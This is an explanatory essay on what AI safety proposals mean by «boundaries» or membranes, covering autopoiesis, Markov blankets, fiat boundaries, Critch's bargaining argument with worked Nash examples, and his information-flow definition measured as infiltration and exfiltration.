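# What AI safety proposals mean by «boundaries» and membranes: self-production, information flow or agreed interface

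## Three meanings of "boundary" and how to tell which one a proposal needs

In AI safety, "boundaries" refers to a family of proposals about how an AI should treat people and other living things. They share the idea that every living system has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, and that a safe AI leaves this boundary intact unless the system lets the AI through. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, began a series of essays on the idea in 2022. Critch writes the word in guillemets, «boundaries», to mark it as a technical term for whatever approximately separates a living system from its environment, such as a cell membrane or a national border. Chris Lakin, who has gathered much of the later work, prefers the term "membranes".

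Boundaries are appealing because nobody can write down everything that people value, and "don't break in" looks like a much shorter instruction. But somebody still has to tell the AI where the inside begins, and how to do that depends on the kind of boundary. The vocabulary comes from biology, where a membrane is a film of molecules that a cell builds around itself. A national border, by contrast, exists because governments and travellers act as though it does. Much of the mathematics in these proposals concerns a third kind, a way of dividing up variables so that little information gets past the ones that form the boundary. An argument that is sound for one kind may fail for another.

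### Boundaries that a system makes for itself

The biological concept is called autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-production. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced it in the early 1970s, and their book *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980) gives the full definition. They use "machine" for any system defined by the relations among its parts, so living things are machines too. An autopoietic machine is a network of processes that produce components. These components react with one another to keep regenerating the network that produced them, and they make the network a distinct body by fixing where in space it begins and ends.

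A living cell shows how the two jobs fit together. The cell takes in nutrients, and its enzymes (proteins that speed up particular reactions) turn them into more enzymes and into lipids, the fatty molecules that make up the membrane. The membrane keeps the enzymes and their half-finished products close enough together to go on reacting. Without it, they would drift apart, the reactions would stop, and the cell would have no new lipids to repair the membrane. The cycle of production and repair persists even as individual molecules come and go. *A heterogenetic theory of living systems* (2026) describes the boundary as "produced from within".

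*Selectively advantageous instability in biotic and pre-biotic systems* describes an early computer simulation that reduces the loop to a few rules. On a flat grid, a catalyst joins loose units into pairs, pairs link into chains, and chains fall apart on their own. Loose units can pass through a chain, but the catalyst can't. After six rounds, a closed chain had formed around the catalyst, trapping the only thing that could make new wall while still letting in raw material.

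A self-producing system needs a boundary and an internal reaction network that produce and sustain each other. *Towards new concepts for a biological neuroscience of consciousness* reprints a checklist on which a bacterium qualifies but a virus does not, because the virus has a boundary and no reaction network inside it. Mitochondria, the compartments that supply a cell with energy, have both but still fail, because on this classification the two do not produce and sustain each other. A car fails more clearly because, as Maturana and Varela point out, the processes that make its parts take place elsewhere and have nothing to do with how it runs. They call such machines allopoietic, meaning that the machines produce something other than themselves.

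Many more things maintain themselves than produce themselves. A candle flame is the standard example. Mossio and colleagues (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, explain that the flame keeps the temperature above the point at which wax vapour burns, vaporises more wax, and sets up the air currents that bring in oxygen and carry off the waste. The flame therefore helps maintain the conditions for its own existence, as do whirlwinds and hurricanes, but it does not make the wick. *A Matter of Time* (2026) distinguishes organisms from flames and vortices on the grounds that an organism produces and repairs the structures that channel its own processes, whereas a flame or vortex relies on structures it did not make.

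The terminology is misleading because Mossio and colleagues attribute "organizational closure" to the flame, while later writers in the same tradition reserve closure for organisms. The distinction between flames and organisms is also open to dispute, since the number of structures one counts in a burning candle depends partly on how one describes it. The distinction still matters a good deal when deciding what to protect, because a rule that protects everything that maintains itself would also protect hurricanes.

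Self-production alone does not explain why a boundary deserves respect. Biologists disagree about whether it even gives a system norms of its own. Mossio and colleagues think that self-maintenance does, in the sense that the system must behave in certain ways or cease to exist. Maturana and Varela call living systems purposeless and attribute all talk of goals to the observer. Even if Mossio and colleagues are right, their view provides only a standard for how the system itself is doing. A proposal still needs a premise from outside biology to establish that anyone else ought to care.

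It is also unclear whether self-production needs an enclosing wall. *Autocatalysis, Autopoiesis, and the Opportunity Cost of Individuality* (Kliska and Nehaniv, 2024) reconsiders this requirement using a three-dimensional simulation of chemical networks that sustain their own production. If the paper is right to drop the requirement, finding a self-producing system and finding its edge are separate tasks.

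### Boundaries in the statistics

A Markov blanket belongs to probability theory and has no substance. Take a collection of variables, quantities that can have different values, and call some of them the inside and others the outside. A further set of variables is a Markov blanket between them if, once its values are known, learning about the outside tells you nothing more about the inside. In symbols, with the upright bar read as "given":

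p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket)

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" for Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables with an arrow from each variable to those that depend directly on it. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, explains the idea with a network of six variables, which is easier to follow if we give them household meanings. The temperature of a room depends on whether the heater is on and whether the window is open, and it affects whether the butter is soft. The open window also lets in street noise. The sixth variable, a coin toss in another town, is unconnected to the rest.

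A variable's blanket consists of its parents (the variables with arrows into it), its children (the variables it has arrows into) and its co-parents (the other parents of its children). The heater has no parents in this network. Its only child is the temperature, whose other parent is the window, so the heater's blanket consists of the temperature and the window.

The heater's blanket includes the window because the two, otherwise unrelated, become linked once somebody reads the thermometer. If the room is cold although the heater is on, the window is probably open. Someone who knew only the temperature could therefore get a clue about the heater from the street noise, but the noise would tell them nothing more about the heater if they also knew whether the window was open. The window may be on the far side of the room, so a blanket need not surround anything.

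Real systems rarely meet the condition exactly, so one wants a measure of how badly they miss it. The usual one is conditional mutual information. Write X for the inside, Y for the outside and B for the blanket:

I(X; Y | B) = Σ p(x, y, b) log₂ [ p(x, y | b) / ( p(x | b) p(y | b) ) ]

The sum runs over all combinations of values. The fraction compares how often inside and outside values occur together, given the blanket, with how often they would if the blanket screened them off from each other. If it does, every fraction is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the total is 0. A total above zero is the amount of leakage in bits.

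Suppose someone outside a closed room tosses a fair coin, a lamp in the room lights up for heads, and a person inside writes down what the lamp shows. The coin and the notebook always agree, so they share one bit of information. Their conditional mutual information given the lamp is zero, because all of that information came through the lamp. Now suppose the lamp breaks and stays dark, but the person overhears the result through the wall and records it correctly nine times in ten. The conditional mutual information is then about 0.53 bits, which is the amount of information that bypassed the official channel, the lamp.

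The measure picks up correlation, whatever the cause. If two flasks are filled from the same bottle and sealed, the contents of one remain an excellent guide to the contents of the other, although nothing passes through the glass. A test for influence has to include time: it checks whether the outside now improves a prediction of the inside a moment later, given the present state of the inside and of the blanket. An information-flow partition is a division of the world into inside, boundary and outside that does well on a test of this sort. Even then, a better prediction is only evidence of influence, since a common cause missing from the listed variables can produce the same pattern.

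Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "blanket". For Pearl, a blanket was a feature of a model, used for calculation. In the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, whose theory of active inference treats perception and action as a single process of statistical inference, it became a feature of the organism itself, like a skin. Bruineberg and colleagues call the modelling tool a Pearl blanket and the supposed physical boundary a Friston blanket. They accept the use of Pearl blankets, but argue that the mathematics behind them doesn't show that Friston blankets exist, so anyone who claims that they do has to argue for extra assumptions.

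Their main example is a simulation that Friston published in 2013, in which particles drift in a fluid and act on their neighbours. Friston tabulated which particles affect which others electrochemically, labelled the eight most densely connected ones "internal", and took their parents, children and co-parents as the blanket. On a plot, the blanket surrounds the internal particles much as a membrane would. But the forces act only at short range, so it is unsurprising that the blanket of a dense clump is whatever lies around it. Friston also left the simulation's Newtonian forces out of the table without giving a reason.

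More important for anyone who hopes to discover boundaries this way, the procedure had already picked out an inside before it looked for a blanket. In a larger network of their own, Bruineberg and colleagues label one variable as internal and find its blanket, then label a different variable and get a different blanket. A defender can reasonably reply that density of connection is hardly an arbitrary way to choose, and that nobody should expect an agent to have just one boundary. But the result then depends heavily on the criterion for choosing, which a safety proposal has to supply. The result also depends on whose model is used. An AI that refuses to cross the blankets in its own model of the world respects the boundaries in that model, which may omit a variable that matters to someone, and calculating the blankets won't correct that omission.

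### Boundaries by agreement

The useful vocabulary for borders and property lines comes from the philosophers Barry Smith and Achille Varzi. Their *Fiat and Bona Fide Boundaries* (1997) calls a boundary bona fide if it follows a gap in space or a change in the quality of the material, as the surface of a tennis ball does. A fiat boundary follows neither. Smith's *On Drawing Lines on a Map* defines it as a boundary that exists only because people have marked something off. Many boundaries combine the two kinds. The North Sea has real shores, but only a decision separates it from the Atlantic where they meet.

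Smith and Varzi observe that people kill each other over fiat boundaries. Shared beliefs and customs, often backed by legal penalties, sustain these boundaries, which can pass from one generation to the next. If a government runs barbed wire along a border, the wire is a real obstacle, but in Smith and Varzi's view the fiat boundary has not become a bona fide one, and something more substantial has begun to replace it.

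The fiat category is broader than AI proposals need. It includes, for example, the line between the upper and middle thigh bone in a surgical atlas, which no one enforces. A conventional interface is a line, or a set of permitted interactions, that holds because people respect it or because laws or programs enforce it. Some conventional interfaces have no physical location. For example, a bank account has no physical edge, but rules specify exactly who may do what to it.

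Perhaps no boundary is entirely bona fide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boundary* (2004) raises the worry that even the surface of an ordinary object, looked at closely, is an outline we draw around a swarm of particles. That may well be true of exactly where a cell membrane stops, but whether the membrane holds its enzymes doesn't depend on our opinion.

### A cell, a flask and Wyoming

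These properties can come apart, as three ordinary objects show.

| | Does it make its own boundary? | Does little influence bypass the boundary? | Does the boundary depend on agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living cell | Yes | Roughly | No |
| Sealed flask | No | Yes, for most purposes | No |
| Wyoming | No | No | Yes |

The cell qualifies only "roughly" because its membrane has to let things through. Food, waste and signals cross it constantly, which is compatible with a good partition as long as the crossings show up in the membrane's variables. But heat, radiation and mechanical shocks may get in without leaving much trace in the variables the modeller has listed for the membrane.

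A sealed flask, especially one silvered like a thermos, can do better than a cell on that score. But a glassmaker produced its wall, and the contents do nothing to maintain or repair it. The biologists Maturana and Varela hold that an observer sets the boundaries of any allopoietic machine, while the philosophers Smith and Varzi treat the surface of a flask as a model case of a bona fide boundary. These claims are compatible, because an observer can choose whether "the system" means the glass, the gas inside or both without changing where the glass physically ends.

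Wyoming's borders follow lines of latitude and longitude, and *The Formal Ontology of Boundaries* lists the state with Colorado and Utah among those whose borders ignore the terrain. Wind, rivers and radio waves cross them freely. Wyoming's border as it stands cannot be even a leaky Markov blanket, because a geometrical line has no temperature, pressure or other variables. Traffic counts on the roads could be used instead, but Nebraska's weather would still predict Wyoming's even when those counts are known.

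Not everyone will accept the "No" under self-production for Wyoming. Stafford Beer, a theorist of management and control systems, wrote in a preface to Maturana and Varela's work that firms, hospitals and whole countries are autopoietic (self-producing). Maturana and Varela left the question of human societies open. If Beer is right and a state government keeps reproducing its own offices and habits, the institution would be self-producing, but Congress would still have drawn the state's border.

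A human being has a boundary in all three senses. The body grows its own skin, the skin and senses channel much of what gets in, and law and custom forbid others to touch a person without consent. That is probably why discussions of people switch so easily between meanings, and why an argument can start with cells and end with legal rights without anyone noticing that the meaning has changed.

### The removal test

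You can tell which kind of boundary an argument needs by removing one of the boundary's properties and checking whether the conclusion still follows. This removal test shows what the argument depends on, which may differ from what its author says it depends on.

Removing a property from an example usually means switching to another example that lacks it. A living cell can't lose self-production and otherwise stay the same, because it dies and its membrane soon fails. But one can replace the cell with a flask, or the house with a field, and check whether the argument still holds.

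One might argue that a surgical robot may leave a small tear in a cell membrane alone because the membrane will reseal. The argument fails for a flask, because it would not reseal, but it holds for any wall that mends itself, whether or not the system makes every part of that wall. It therefore depends on self-repair but doesn't require full autopoiesis. The reason for keeping an exam paper in a safe depends only on information flow. The safe is not alive, and the reason would hold even among candidates with no respect for rules, but the precaution fails if a photograph of the paper gets out, even if the safe is undamaged. A farmer who sows an unfenced field because the neighbours won't harvest it is relying on agreement, since anyone can see the crop or walk in, and the field did not make its own edges.

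This test has two complications. First, either property may be enough to support the argument, so that it fails only when both are removed. A locked diary is safe from a thief who ignores manners, and a polite guest won't read it even if it is unlocked, so one has to remove both the lock and the manners to see that the diary needs at least one of them. Second, losing a property may weaken a conclusion without destroying it. For example, "the AI must never enter" might become "the AI should have a good reason to enter". The property then supported part of the conclusion, and the test has to measure how much of the original remains.

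## A protected place to walk away to: Critch's argument from bargaining

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, gives six examples of boundaries: a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, the firewall around a local computer network, a lasting separation between two social groups, and a national border. Critch uses the word to mean a layer that separates a living system from its surroundings, physically or cognitively, and whose position isn't entirely a matter of the system's opinion. Critch writes that it doesn't "just mean an arbitrary constraint or social norm". Lakin, posting as Chipmonk (2023), in *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]*, gives that remark as the reason for often writing "membranes". Critch also considered calling the sequence "membranes", but kept "boundaries" because it suggests social norms.

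Some of the examples fit the description better than others. Unlike a body, which grows its own skin, a family buys its fence. Two social groups that have stopped speaking have no layer between them, and a border may be only lines on a map, as Wyoming's is. Critch also describes an employee, Alex, who would like to hug his boss in a culture where people ask before touching. Critch treats the boss's personal space as the boundary and asking permission as the protocol for crossing it. Nothing physical marks the edge of that space, and it would be smaller in a culture of huggers, so at least one of Critch's boundaries exists because of a norm.

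### What each side gets if talks fail

The argument starts from a weakness in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Game theorists look for equilibria, outcomes in which no player would gain by changing course alone. Folk theorems show that when players meet repeatedly or can make commitments, a huge range of outcomes can be equilibria, so finding them does little to predict what players will do or show what they should do. Bargaining theory narrows the range by setting conditions for a reasonable agreement. Its best-known solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, depends on the disagreement point, meaning what each party gets if negotiation fails.

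Call the parties A and B, their payoffs from an agreement uA and uB, and their fallbacks dA and dB. Nash's solution is the agreement that makes this product as large as possible:

(uA − dA) × (uB − dB)

Suppose A and B have 100 to divide and each values money linearly, so that every extra unit is worth as much as the last. If A gets x, B gets 100 − x, and the product is (x − dA)(100 − x − dB). The two factors always add up to 100 − dA − dB, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. Setting them equal gives A's share:

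x = (100 + dA − dB) / 2

Each party first receives its fallback, and the two split the rest equally. If both would go home with nothing, each gets 50. Now suppose A can wreck B's home at no loss to itself, which would leave B at −40. An agreement is then worth 140 more than the two fallbacks together, so each party gains 70 over its fallback, and A ends up with 70 and B with 30. A gets 20 more because it can threaten B's home, and it never has to carry out the threat.

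| If talks fail | dA | dB | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both go home safely | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| A wrecks B's home | 0 | −40 | 70 | 30 |
| A wrecks B's home, and doing so costs A 10 | −10 | −40 | 65 | 35 |
| Each wrecks the other's home | −40 | −40 | 50 | 50 |
| Both go home safely, but A's home is worth 30 more | 30 | 0 | 65 | 35 |

A gains from a threat whenever carrying it out would hurt B more than it would hurt A, provided that B believes it. Protecting B's home restores the even split, but so does giving B an equal threat, so an even split doesn't prove that anyone is safe. Two neighbours who can each burn the other's house down agree on 50 each, but each loses 40 if the talks go wrong. As the last row shows, protecting what people already have also protects the advantage of whoever has more, so boundaries don't always make bargains fair.

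Utility theory can't supply the fallbacks by itself. Its standard axioms, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, leave open the zero and the unit of each person's scale. Celsius and Fahrenheit similarly differ in both. Critch wants to use boundaries to determine which outcome counts as zero.

Fallbacks also change while people negotiate. In Critch's example, one side of a business negotiation makes an unacceptable threat. If the talks had failed without a threat, the other side would have gone home and left the threatener alone. Instead it goes to the police, who arrest the threatener. The threatener's fallback therefore depends on what happened during the talks. Critch notes that Nash wrote about this limitation in 1953, three years after proposing the solution.

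Kalai and Kalai's "coco" (cooperative-competitive) solution is an alternative that doesn't need a constant disagreement point. It splits the largest available total evenly and then adjusts for how the two would fare in a pure contest. In the example, A would finish that contest 40 ahead, so A gets 50 plus half of that lead, which is 70 again. Critch objects that the coco solution assumes transferable utility, meaning value that one party can hand to the other like money, and that this involves comparing different people's utilities. John Wentworth replied in a comment that it needs only money and stakes small enough for the value of money to be roughly linear. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that the stakes are far too large in the games that matter most, such as superintelligent AIs deciding what to do with the cosmos. Either way, the coco solution still gives A more for being able to do damage,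 and preventing that requires protecting B's home.

### What protects the home

Critch suggests looking for protection in three places, in order. The first is a physical boundary strong enough for each party to disengage and live on what is inside, "taking your ball and going home". If there isn't one, a social convention may protect the boundary. Failing that, one can ask what the parties would have agreed to behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which position each would occupy. Critch suggests that if they would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries, they may in a sense have already made that agreement.

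The removal test shows fairly clearly that this argument, like the locked diary, fails only when B has neither a physical barrier nor a convention to protect it. Nash's formula uses only dA and dB, so it makes no difference why dB is 0. The split is 50/50 whether B lives in a stone tower that A can't damage or in a tent that everyone in the valley leaves alone. Self-production isn't needed, because B is just as safe in a tower that somebody else built. The protected thing doesn't even need an edge, since money in a bank account is as good a fallback as a house.

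A convention can work without making the home any stronger. If A would be arrested for wrecking it, and arrest would leave A 40 worse off, A's fallback drops to −40. B's fallback is still −40, so the split is 50/50.

The veil of ignorance is the weakest of the three. Someone who might turn out to be either party has equal chances of getting 70 or 30 if homes are unprotected, an average of 50, and is certain to get 50 if they are protected. People who value money linearly, as the example assumes, would be indifferent, so they need another reason to choose protection. The obvious one is that talks sometimes fail. If that happens one time in ten and A then carries out the threat, the average is 43 without protection and 45 with it. Dislike of risk would strengthen the case, as would the cost of guards and weapons. But even an agreement that both would have made leaves dB at −40 unless A acts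 on it.

A home also protects B's fallback only to the extent that B can live on what is inside. If B's water comes from a stream that rises on A's land, A can lower dB without crossing the fence. Living things are especially exposed to this pressure; a cell, for example, can starve with its membrane intact. The bargaining argument depends on B having a safe fallback, and a rule against entry secures that only when the danger comes from entry.

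Vladimir Nesov raised a different complication in a comment on Critch's essay. There may be several fallbacks, one inside another. When a conflict breaches one boundary, the parties can bargain again from a tighter and less comfortable one, as a family that loses its yard can fall back to the house, and then from a tighter one still if that fails. On this view, each stage of the conflict has its own disagreement point, and a single boundary sets only one of them.

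Critch also hopes that boundaries will select the disagreement point, which protection alone can't do. A law that awards A 80 and B 20 whenever talks fail fixes the fallbacks as firmly as any wall, and Nash's solution then gives A 80. To prefer "each goes home" to this law, we need a reason to treat home as the natural starting point. The fact that a boundary is more than an arbitrary line could provide that reason.

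Critch wrote that, apart from some work on embedded agency (the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about), most formal descriptions of rational agents miss the fact that living systems need and maintain boundaries. Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, objected that this ignored a good deal of research, including Friston's and "the whole autopoiesis field". Critch accepted the references but said that the claim was about utility-based fields such as economics and game theory, and pointed out that the essay's title calls boundaries a missing concept "from utility theory".

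That is a fair answer about the literature, and Kulveit had already granted that economists and game theorists seldom think this way. If they read Maturana and Varela, they would learn that a cell makes its own membrane, but this would matter in a bargaining problem only if it changed how easily an opponent could do damage. A membrane that repairs itself may be harder to hold hostage, but a house may gain the same protection from regular maintenance by other people.

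### Jobs and private lives

In the index to the *«Boundaries» Sequence* (2022), Critch planned to move from game theory to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and then to AI alignment and existential risk. The second essay, from August 2022, therefore deals mostly with people and their work. It treats a job as a range of affairs that someone is responsible for watching and handling, so a man called Alex may have jobs as an office manager, a husband and a neighbour. Critch credits effective altruism with widening people's idea of their job to include distant problems such as global poverty, but thinks the same habit of breaking down boundaries led some members to let work take over their private lives until they burned out.

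Ideally, Alex's job consists of things that he handles well and that won't harm him if they go wrong. As the job changes, he may need to put boundaries around the vulnerable parts of his life. The essay describes these boundaries as socially reinforced constraints, which is close to a meaning that Critch had said was too narrow. Lakin later asked where the membrane in work/life balance was supposed to be.

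Another reader wanted more to connect these cases with the game theory, which is possible at least for work. Suppose Alex is negotiating his pay with an employer who also owns his flat, and most of his friends work in the same office. If he walks out he loses much more than a salary, so his fallback is low and he will settle for less. A flat of his own and some friends elsewhere would raise his fallback. This boundary between work and private life has the same effect as the protected home in the numerical example, although it consists of leases, habits and acquaintances.

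Critch extends the idea to "pivotal acts", in which a single institution does something drastic to make the world safer. Carrying out such a plan would violate many boundaries. Critch suspects that AI companies resist taking on the safety of the whole world partly because it would feel like overstepping. Readers replied that unwillingness to give up profit is enough to explain the resistance. To support the overstepping explanation, Critch reports finding it easier to persuade people to take part in a shared process than to back a plan that puts one institution in control. But a shared process usually also requires less of each company, so this experience is only weak evidence for one explanation over the other.

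### Would strangers settle on the same rule?

Critch's later essay *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), which also defines boundaries in terms of information flow, gives a reason to start from "each goes home." Critch labels the idea speculation but expects there is a theorem behind it. The conjecture is that living systems of almost any kind tend to develop standard protocols for respecting one another's boundaries when they come to live together. Respect for boundaries would then be what game theorists call a Schelling point, an option that people choose without consulting one another because each expects the others to choose it. For example, two people who have to meet in Paris and can't communicate will probably both try the Eiffel Tower at noon.

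Critch bases the conjecture on the idea that very different minds can understand a boundary. Most preferences depend on the history and tastes of whoever has them. Preferences about boundaries can be expressed in terms of mutual information and causation, which in principle mean the same to everyone, so Critch thinks they are more likely to win wide agreement. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* gives the Belmont Report as an existing example. The report, the American code of ethics for research on human subjects, requires scientists to respect people's autonomy. Critch admires it for stating directly how science, as a highly intelligent non-human institution, should treat human beings.

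The Belmont Report is itself a written convention, and being easy to state in mathematics can't be enough to recommend a privacy rule. A rule that everybody must share everything with everybody uses the same mathematics but requires more information flow, so strangers who knew only the mathematics of Shannon and Pearl would have no reason yet to prefer privacy to total openness.

*Acausal normalcy*, which Critch published in March 2023, extends the conjecture to civilizations that can never meet. "Acausal" refers to agreement between parties with no causal contact, each of whom works out what the other would accept. Critch thinks such parties would mostly settle on general norms, much as moral philosophers try to, and expects respect for boundaries to be among them. Respecting a boundary here means making one's approach depend on the consent of whoever is on the other side. "You should get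 my consent before entering my home" is such a norm, while a duty to follow each season's fashions has much less to do with boundaries. Critch also argues that companies shouldn't have free access to each other's bank accounts, and that aliens should obtain our consent in some way before visiting Earth.

Many people feel that the norm about homes goes deeper than the one about fashion. Critch claims this is because it concerns a boundary, but puts off making a strong case for it. A later reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* called a central role for boundaries somewhat plausible but far from clear, and observed that Critch had produced few compelling mathematical models to support it. The reviewer added that, for all we know, most civilizations hate logarithmic spirals and have a norm against them that we have never suspected.

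Critch returned to the matter in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), which does give a reason for preferring respect to its opposite. Critch asks how a vast range of civilizations would answer "Is stealing good or bad?" if all of them were trying to give the same answer. Critch argues that the case for "bad" is short and general, because anything with plans and resources needs some of them to stay put. The case for "good" takes contrived assumptions, because a society whose parts all had to guard their supplies against each other would waste a great deal of effort. Any civilization can notice this asymmetry and expect the others to notice it, so they converge on "bad". Critch adds that a civilization might recognise this as the shared answer and go on stealing.

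This is a better argument than the one from mathematical simplicity, but it requires a weaker notion of boundary. *Schelling Goodness* defines stealing as violating an agent's resource boundaries without permission, in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what. The definition excludes stable predation and parasitism because everyone concerned can anticipate them. A fox that eats a rabbit breaks through its skin, but where foxes regularly eat rabbits, this doesn't count as stealing. The argument therefore depends more on expectations than on the skin, and settled expectations about who may take what are a large part of a conventional interface.

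Critics also doubt that everyone would be answering the same question. *Schelling Goodness* considers civilizations that forbid stealing from their own members but allow stealing from outsiders. Critch argues that they already have the norm against stealing on a small scale and could see how it extends to larger ones. One reader didn't dispute that these civilizations could work out the shared answer to Critch's question, but thought they would find the question unnatural because "stealing" covers two acts that they judge differently. If asked about each act separately, the reader thought, they would more readily agree that robbing one's own group is bad and robbing others is good. If so, the norm that strangers settle on depends on how the question is worded.

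A comment on *«Boundaries», Part 3a* reverses Critch's order of explanation. Critch starts with living systems that have boundaries and asks how they coordinate. The commenter thinks that people draw boundaries because they need to coordinate, and that they should ask which boundaries suit their situation and goals. Two people locked in a tiny closet can't set boundaries around personal space, but they still have to get along. A baby acquires boundaries gradually, and a dying person may lose them over years. The commenter compares boundaries to cars, which are so good at getting us around that we might forget to get out of them.

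Another reader answered that personal space in a closet isn't a «boundary» in Critch's sense, because nobody sets or establishes «boundaries» of that kind. That reply works for skin, which both people in the closet still have. It helps Critch less, because his first essay gave the boss's personal space as an example of a boundary. The baby is a harder case, because its skin is complete long before anyone thinks it should decide where to live. The list of things that others may not do without asking grows over those years, and the skin doesn't determine what belongs on it.

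Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's essay *Constructing and coordinating around complex boundaries* (2025) doesn't discuss Critch, but it helps to explain why only some lines become focal. To enforce a norm together, people need something close to common knowledge of where the line is, meaning that each knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. They therefore look for simple lines. Benson-Tilsen argues that simplicity is relative to what everyone already knows that everyone knows, so people can make a complicated line simple by spreading the knowledge it depends on. One example is whether it is acceptable to discard an embryo before it has neurons. If people aren't sure that others know when neurons develop, a permissive rule may sound to them like permission to kill, and they will prefer a blunt ban. Once the facts are common knowledge, the later line can hold. Benson-Tilsen calls the result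 a terraced slope, as opposed to a slippery one.

If this is right, restricting information flow is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a line focal. Wyoming's borders are easy to coordinate on because everyone can find them on a map, although they block almost no information. A fertilised egg has a membrane from the start, yet people still disagree about how embryos should be treated. Critch could reply that his conjecture concerns what many kinds of living systems converge on in the long run, while Benson-Tilsen describes human politics. That may be so, but the long-run claim is still unproved, whereas we can observe people choosing lines in human politics.

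None of this gives the stronger party much reason to join in. In the numerical example, a convention that protects B's home leaves A 20 worse off, so A will need either something in return or a reason to fear refusing. The reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* made the same point about norms between civilizations: the usual argument for being nice to others, that they will then be nice to you, has less force for an agent they can't threaten. Critch doesn't rely on these norms to protect us from AI, and says in *Acausal normalcy* that he strongly suspects AI systems would not discover and obey them automatically.

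## Critch's formal definition: a partition measured by information flow

If AI systems won't learn to respect boundaries by themselves, someone has to define boundaries for them. Critch attempted a definition in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (October 2022). It describes a living system as (a) a part of the world, with (b) a boundary that approximately separates its inside from everything else, so that little causal influence bypasses the boundary. Clause (c) adds that some features of the boundary direct influence outward and others direct it inward. Clause (d) requires the boundary and the inside to jointly make decisions that maintain all four properties. The first three clauses are only about separation, and Critch gives two numbers that measure how good the separation is.

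### Four parts and the arrows between them

Clause (a) calls for a model of the world the system belongs to. Critch uses a Markov chain, a process in which the present state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. At each time step the world is in some state W, and a transition rule gives the probability of every possible next state. W is the complete state of the world, including the system and its boundary, rather than anyone's simplified mental picture of it. Critch knowingly leaves out relativity and quantum mechanics, and doubts that either omission makes the concept useless.

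Critch then divides W into four parts. The viscera, V, are the inside of the system, and the environment, E, is everything beyond its boundary. The boundary has two parts. The active boundary, A, consists of features that the viscera mainly control, which we can think of as actions. The passive boundary, P, consists of features that the environment mainly controls, which we can think of as perceptions. For a person, V might include the state of the brain, A the movements of the hands and mouth, and P the activity of the retina and eardrum. The four parts must not overlap, and together they must fix the state of the whole world.

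The parts don't have to be regions of space. In a comment on *Boundaries vs Frames*, a follow-up by the alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant, Critch claims that one can often express social boundaries as Markov blankets in a space more abstract than physical space. This lets the definition cover two social groups that have stopped speaking, but it also leaves the choice of variables open. Someone has to propose a division before anyone can score it, which is especially awkward for agents that move around.

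Clauses (b) and (c) restrict which parts may directly affect which others from one step to the next. Critch draws these restrictions as a Pearl-style causal diagram.

| Part at the next step | Arrows from | No arrow from |
|---|---|---|
| Viscera | V, A, P | E |
| Active boundary | V, A, P | E |
| Passive boundary | A, P, E | V |
| Environment | A, P, E | V |

The environment can't directly affect the viscera or the actions, and the viscera can't directly affect the environment or the perceptions. If you read a clock and tell a friend the time, the clock changes your retina, your retina changes your brain, your brain moves your mouth, and your mouth moves the air. Each change takes a step. The two parts of the boundary, perceptions and actions, may directly affect each other, as when you hear your own voice.

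### Measuring the leaks

No organism meets these conditions exactly, so Critch measures how far it falls short. The measure is conditional mutual information, which Critch writes as Mut, applied from one step to the next. With a prime for the next step:

Infiltration = Agg Mut( (V′, A′) ; E | V, A, P )

Exfiltration = Agg Mut( (P′, E′) ; V | A, P, E )

Infiltration is the number of bits you would gain about a system's next viscera and actions by learning the state of the environment, if you already knew the system's viscera, actions and perceptions. It is zero if everything from outside enters through the perceptions, P. Exfiltration is the number of bits you would gain about the next perceptions and environment by learning the viscera, if you already knew the boundary and everything outside it. For a person, exfiltration measures the information that leaves the brain by some route other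 than speech and action, as in mind-reading. "Agg" stands for any way of combining the figures for separate steps into one, such as an average or a maximum.

The person who overheard coin tosses through a wall makes a good test case. At each step somebody outside tosses a fair coin, E. The lamp in the room, P, is broken and stays dark. The person sits still, so A never changes, and V is the latest result in the person's memory. At the next step, V′ matches the coin nine times in ten. Nothing in V, A or P gives a clue to the present toss, so the calculation needs only V′ and E. Each of the two matching combinations has probability 0.45 and each mismatch has probability 0.05, whereas all four would have probability 0.25 if memory and coin were unrelated. Infiltration per step is therefore

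0.9 × log₂(0.45 / 0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.05 / 0.25) ≈ 0.763 − 0.232 ≈ 0.53 bits

| How often V′ matches the coin | Infiltration per step |
|---|---|
| Always | 1 bit |
| 9 times in 10 | 0.53 bits |
| 6 times in 10 | 0.03 bits |
| 5 times in 10 | 0 bits |
| 1 time in 10 | 0.53 bits |

Infiltration drops quickly as the wall gets thicker. A listener who is right six times in ten beats guessing by a quarter as much as one who is right nine times in ten, but the infiltration is only about an eighteenth as large. The last row describes somebody who systematically mishears. Their memory is wrong nine times in ten, but it gets the same score as one that is right nine times in ten because it carries just as much information about the coin.

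Taking the maximum over steps instead of the average can change which of two situations looks worse. Suppose that in one room the wall is soundproof except for one step in a thousand, when the person hears the toss with 90% accuracy. In another room the person hears every toss with 60% accuracy. The first room is far leakier by the maximum, at 0.53 bits against 0.03, but the second is more than fifty times leakier by the average. The definition allows either measure, though someone worried about a single fatal breach would want the maximum.

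Critch also suggests that later work could add a parameter for the length of a step, but doesn't think it crucial. Yet step length can greatly change the measured infiltration. If the lamp is repaired and the wall soundproofed, each toss reaches the lamp after one second and the person's memory a second later. Infiltration is then zero with one-second steps but one bit with two-second steps, because the present toss determines the next memory while the lamp still shows an older toss. The signal still travels only through the lamp, but it does so between two observations. Steps therefore have to be short compared with the time a signal takes to cross the boundary.

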